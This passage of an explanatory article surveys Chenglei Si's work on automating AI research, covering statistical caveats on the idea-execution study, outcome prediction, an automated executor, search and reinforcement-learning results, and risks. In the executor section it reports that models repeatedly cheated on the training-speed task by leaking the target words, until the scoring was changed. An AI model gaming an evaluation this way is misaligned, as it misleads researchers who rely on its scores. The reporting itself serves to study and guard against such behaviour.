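(6.00 − 5.48) + (5.10 − 4.83) = 0.79.

The AI ideas' scores actually fell by 1.83 points more than the human ideas' scores, so luck could account for up to about 43% of the difference. If luck explained only half of what made the starting scores unusual, its share would be about 22%. Even at 43%, about one point of the difference would remain, although in a sample this small it would probably be borderline statistically significant.

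Novelty scores are a useful check because the executed ideas had started close to the full study's averages (5.78 against 5.62 for AI ideas and 4.91 against 4.86 for human ideas). The same calculation attributes only 0.11 points of the 1.04-point difference to luck, so regression to the mean explains very little of the fall in novelty. It also does not affect the scores after execution, in which AI ideas no longer led.

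The proposal scores did not predict the results well. The correlation between overall scores before and after execution was −0.09 among AI ideas and 0.16 among human ideas, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. AI ideas that reviewers found more exciting as proposals tended to score somewhat lower on excitement after execution (−0.32). With about twenty ideas in each group, these figures are very rough, and a modest positive relationship remains possible. In October 2024, before the results were in, Si told The Cognitive Revolution that a reversal would raise doubts about whether even human experts can evaluate research at the idea stage. The weak correlations raise that doubt for human proposals as well as AI ones.

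### Who finished, and what they worked on

Of the 66 participants the team signed up, 23 did not finish. One had an idea too vague to carry out without inventing part of the method, so the team ended that project. The others left for what the team called personal reasons. If people were more likely to give up on weak ideas, the finished projects would make both groups of ideas look better than they were, and would favour the group that lost more of its weak ideas. Random assignment can't prevent this, because people dropped out after they were assigned their ideas.

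Every idea was also for prompting research and had to be feasible within a few months. The gap might be larger or smaller for ideas that require training a new model or running experiments outside computing. The AI ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, so the size of the fall is weak evidence of what a model from late 2026 would propose.

Repeating the study with newer models would be expensive. At the stated rates, pay alone for the 43 projects and their reviews came to roughly $120,000, and the research took about 4,400 hours. This is one reason Si and his colleagues later looked for ways to predict an idea's results or have AI run the experiments.

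## How far does Si think AI research can be automated, and what stands in the way?

Si ultimately wants to automate AI research from the first idea to the finished paper. Evaluation is the obstacle he has returned to most often. After the execution study, he and his colleagues argued that AI needs feedback from real experiments to improve its ideas. People can provide that feedback, but each idea in the study took them about 100 hours, far too long for a system that generates hundreds of ideas at a time. Si has worked on two substitutes for human feedback, a model that predicts how an idea will turn out and a program that runs the experiment.

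### Predicting which idea will win

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, asked whether a model can tell which of two ideas will do better before anyone tests them. They collected pairs of competing methods, such as two ways of tricking a model into breaking its safety rules. Both methods in a pair came from the same conference paper, because results from different papers may reflect different data or settings. The winner was the method that did better on most of the paper's standard tests.

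The team fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 (trained it further) on 6,000 of these pairs and tested it on another 1,585. Each test pair included at least one idea published after GPT-4.1's training data ended in June 2024. A search program also gave the model summaries of earlier papers on related methods.

The fine-tuned model picked the winner 77% of the time. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 scored 51.9%, and other leading models of the period did little better. Wen and colleagues compared those scores to random guessing, which is a little harsh because each model judged every pair twice, with the ideas in opposite order, and an answer that changed with the order counted as wrong. A model that guessed at random each time would have scored only 25%.

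A new method usually beats older ones in the paper that introduces it, so a model could do well just by picking the newer idea. Wen and colleagues checked for this and found similar accuracy whether the newer or the older idea had won. Adding the names of famous labs to the losing ideas did not lead the model to pick them. However, the model tended to favour complicated and specialised ideas, and the team could not rule out that it relied on other superficial clues.

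They also recruited 25 NLP researchers, five for each of five topics, to judge 45 of the pairs. The researchers' majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the fine-tuned model was right on 29 (64.4%). The gap is only seven pairs, though the abstract calls it a large margin. Two equally good judges would differ by at least that much about one time in six, if their mistakes were unrelated. The result is better evidence that experts find the task hard, as the execution study also suggested, than that the model is better at it.

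Finally, the team tried the model on unpublished ideas from the execution study. In 33 cases, it predicted whether a new idea would beat an existing method, and it was right 21 times (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. Wen and colleagues do not report how many of the new ideas beat the existing method, so always predicting the same outcome might have been just as accurate.

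Even a mediocre predictor of research success could save money by suggesting which ideas to test first. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) found that small fine-tuned models can match or beat leading general-purpose models at this kind of prediction. The paper did not show that choosing ideas this way leads to better research.

### Turning an idea into a score

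Si first tried to automate execution in 2024. His agent could write code that ran and returned numbers, but the numbers were often misleading because the agent skipped steps or made poor comparisons. In one case, Si told The Cognitive Revolution, it compared a new text classification method against simple keyword matching, which was far too weak a baseline by then.

Si and Zitong Yang, both at Stanford, jointly led *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), which narrowed the problem to tasks with a clear numerical score. Their team built an automated executor and gave it two tasks, each with working code to improve. One was to train a small language model on web text to a set prediction error as quickly as possible. The other was to train a model to solve mathematics problems, scored by the share it got right.

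The executor has three parts. The implementer sends the idea and the existing code to a language model, which writes ten alternative sets of edits. If a set doesn't fit the existing code, the model receives the error message and can try twice to fix the edits. The implementer keeps the first set that fits. The scheduler then works out what computing hardware the experiment needs and waits until it is free. Finally, the worker runs the experiment and, unless the code crashes, uploads the score.

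During development, models several times cheated on the speed task by letting the small model see the words it was supposed to predict. The team changed the scoring to prevent this. For the mathematics task, the team kept the scoring code in a separate file that the executor could not alter.

When Claude 4.5 Sonnet implemented its own ideas, 84% of the implementations ran and returned a score on the mathematics task, and 90% did on the speed task. When GPT-5 implemented Sonnet's ideas, 42% and 78% did. These percentages do not measure whether the code did what the idea described, which is where the 2024 agent was weak. A low score could therefore come from a bad idea or from a faulty implementation of a good one.

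For example, Sonnet suggested rewarding the mathematics model for giving varied answers to the same problem. Si and colleagues noticed that this closely resembled a recent paper, and took such matches as a sign that AI could plausibly contribute to frontier research. But one version of the idea scored 19.2%, far below the original code's 48%. Either the method did not suit the task or the implementation was faulty.

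### Ten rounds of trial and error

The team first used the executor for evolutionary search, which tests a batch of ideas and builds the next batch partly from the most successful ones. For the mathematics task, a model began by writing 50 ideas, which the executor tested. In the next round, the model wrote 25 variants that combined the strengths of ideas that had beaten the original code. It also wrote 25 new ideas after seeing a random sample of earlier ones to avoid. The executor tested these 50 and added their scores to the record. The share of variants gradually rose in later rounds. The model itself did not change, but its prompt contained more results.

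| | Mathematics problems solved | Time to train the small model |
|---|---|---|
| Original code | 48.0% | 35.9 minutes |
| Best result from the search | 69.4% | 19.7 minutes |
| Best human result | 68.8% | 2.1 minutes |

The best human score in mathematics came from a student on a Stanford course that set the same task as an assignment. The search beat that score by 0.6 points, but this lead means little because the students and the search were all trying to raise their scores on the same set of problems. That favours whoever makes more attempts, and the search tried 500 ideas with each of three models.

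Part of the gain in mathematics came from tuning, which means adjusting existing settings, such as how much the model changes at each training step. Sonnet found that a simpler training formula worked better here than the standard one, and then tuned the settings around it. Si and colleagues classified the winning idea as tuning. It scored two points higher than Sonnet's best idea that needed new code, which reached 67.4%. Tuning probably added more than two points, because several of Sonnet's new-code ideas also used its tuned settings, and Claude 4.5 Opus and GPT-5, which rarely suggested tuning alone, reached only 61.6% and 60.0%.

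On the speed task, the search cut the training time by 45%, but the human record was more than nine times faster. Opus produced the search's best idea, which combined several changes to the small model's design with new settings. The comparison is slightly unfair because the search optimized for the lowest error after 25 minutes, while people on the public leaderboard competed directly on speed.

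Three rounds of feedback-guided search with GPT-5 found clearly better ideas for the speed task than 240 attempts without feedback. But only Opus kept improving as the search went on, while Sonnet and GPT-5 levelled off early.

### Why training raised the average but not the best

The team also tried reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model itself so that high-reward outputs become more likely. They trained Qwen3-30B, a smaller open model, to generate ideas, using the executor's scores as the reward and giving zero to any idea whose code failed.

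On the mathematics task, the average score rose from 25.3% to 34.3% over 40 rounds of training, with failures counted as zero. The best score in each round did not clearly improve. Si and colleagues considered this a serious limitation, because one breakthrough matters more to science than many safe ideas.

The likely reason is that the reward favoured ideas that were less likely to fail. Ideas that followed longer reasoning failed more often, probably because they were more complicated, and the model's reasoning became shorter as training went on. On the speed task, 51 of the 128 ideas in the first round proposed one of two simple changes, either replacing a standard component of the small model with a similar one or averaging versions of the model saved during training. By the end, 119 of the 128 did.

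Fewer failures could explain the entire rise in the average on this task. The reward was 1 divided by the small model's prediction error. The original code had an error of 3.255, so an idea that ran but made no difference would earn

1 / 3.255 ≈ 0.307.

The average reward rose from 0.194 to 0.246. If every idea that ran had only matched the original code, the share of ideas that ran would have risen from 63% to 80%, with no improvement in the ideas themselves.

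Si and colleagues briefly tried three remedies: showing the model earlier results, rewarding longer outputs, and penalising ideas that resembled those from the previous round. The penalty kept the ideas varied, but none of the remedies clearly improved the scores. The 2024 agent had also repeated itself, but here training made the repetition worse.

### What remains hard, and what Si expects

The team did not test whether the winning ideas would help larger models or work on other data. An idea that suits a 25-minute training run may be useless in one that lasts for months. The executor also failed on some promising but complicated ideas, such as those that needed extra software. A better executor might fix that, but the scores would still measure only whether an idea works, not whether it is new or interesting.

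AI reviewers could in principle judge those qualities, but Si told The Cognitive Revolution that it would be questionable to rely on them fully for such a subjective and high-stakes judgement, even if they came to agree more closely with human reviewers. Automated research is therefore most reliable where a program can measure success.

Si was still optimistic in that October 2024 interview. He thought a top conference would accept an automated paper fairly soon, and that his agent's best ideas could already get into ACL, a leading NLP conference. The low scores in the execution study later made this look too hopeful. An early step came in 2025, when an entirely AI-written paper passed peer review at a workshop of the ICLR conference. Wen and colleagues point out that the AI system's developers had picked three papers by hand from 256 candidates. The workshop accepted one of the three.

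Si's mark of a real breakthrough was a best-paper award for a fully automated project. He hoped to see this within three or four years, by late 2027 or late 2028, and called the estimate aggressive. He said the ultimate aim was research beyond the level of an average PhD student, not the mass production of average papers.

In the 2026 paper, Si and colleagues went further and envisioned recursive self-improvement, in which automated AI researchers discover ideas that improve the leading AI models. Their experiments did not achieve this, because the successful ideas improved two small models rather than the much larger ones that generated them.

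Si is a founding member of Recursive, a start-up working on a similar loop of proposing, testing and learning from ideas. In June 2026, Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* reported state-of-the-art results on three benchmarks. One measured how fast small models could be trained, the kind of task on which Si's search had been far behind people in January. Good tests of such systems are still scarce, according to Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*. For that study, the company gave 18 models a related training task and let some of the 153 runs last up to eight days.

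*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites Anthropic figures showing that AI's share of the company's approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. These figures do not measure how often AI's own research ideas succeed. The paper adds that AI systems still have many weaknesses, although in some situations they predict better than human experts which research ideas will succeed. Tentative projections from recent trends suggest that AI will be able to carry out months-long AI research projects by mid-2028, which falls within the period Si gave for a best-paper award.

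### The risks Si and his advisers saw

When they published the 2024 study, Si, Yang and Hashimoto also feared that automated ideation would lead people to flood conferences with weak AI-generated papers and rely on AI to review them too. They worried that ideas across the field might become more alike if many researchers used AI to generate them, partly because the agent in their study had repeated its own ideas.

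They also thought it was unclear how to divide credit for an AI idea among the model's developers, the people who built the research system and those who used it. An AI idea may also draw on earlier work that is hard to trace, as the later dispute about copying showed. They asked researchers to disclose which models they had used and how much people had contributed. In the execution study, Si's team also required participants who published their project to say whether a person or an AI had come up with the idea.

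Another fear was that relying on AI might weaken original thinking and give researchers fewer reasons to work together. Si and his co-authors suggested that people could select AI ideas, give feedback on them and develop them further. Si's homepage also lists an interest in "new forms of human-AI co-intelligence", so he is exploring collaboration between people and AI as well as full automation.

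The most serious danger they discussed was misuse, such as using an ideation agent to devise new attacks. They acknowledged the concern that AI-driven innovation could threaten human survival, but wanted the safety debate to rest on measured capabilities as far as possible. They also called for tests of whether research agents behave safely. But careful measurement is slow. Si's first study took about a year, while AI's share of Anthropic's research work rose from 1% to 26% in five months.
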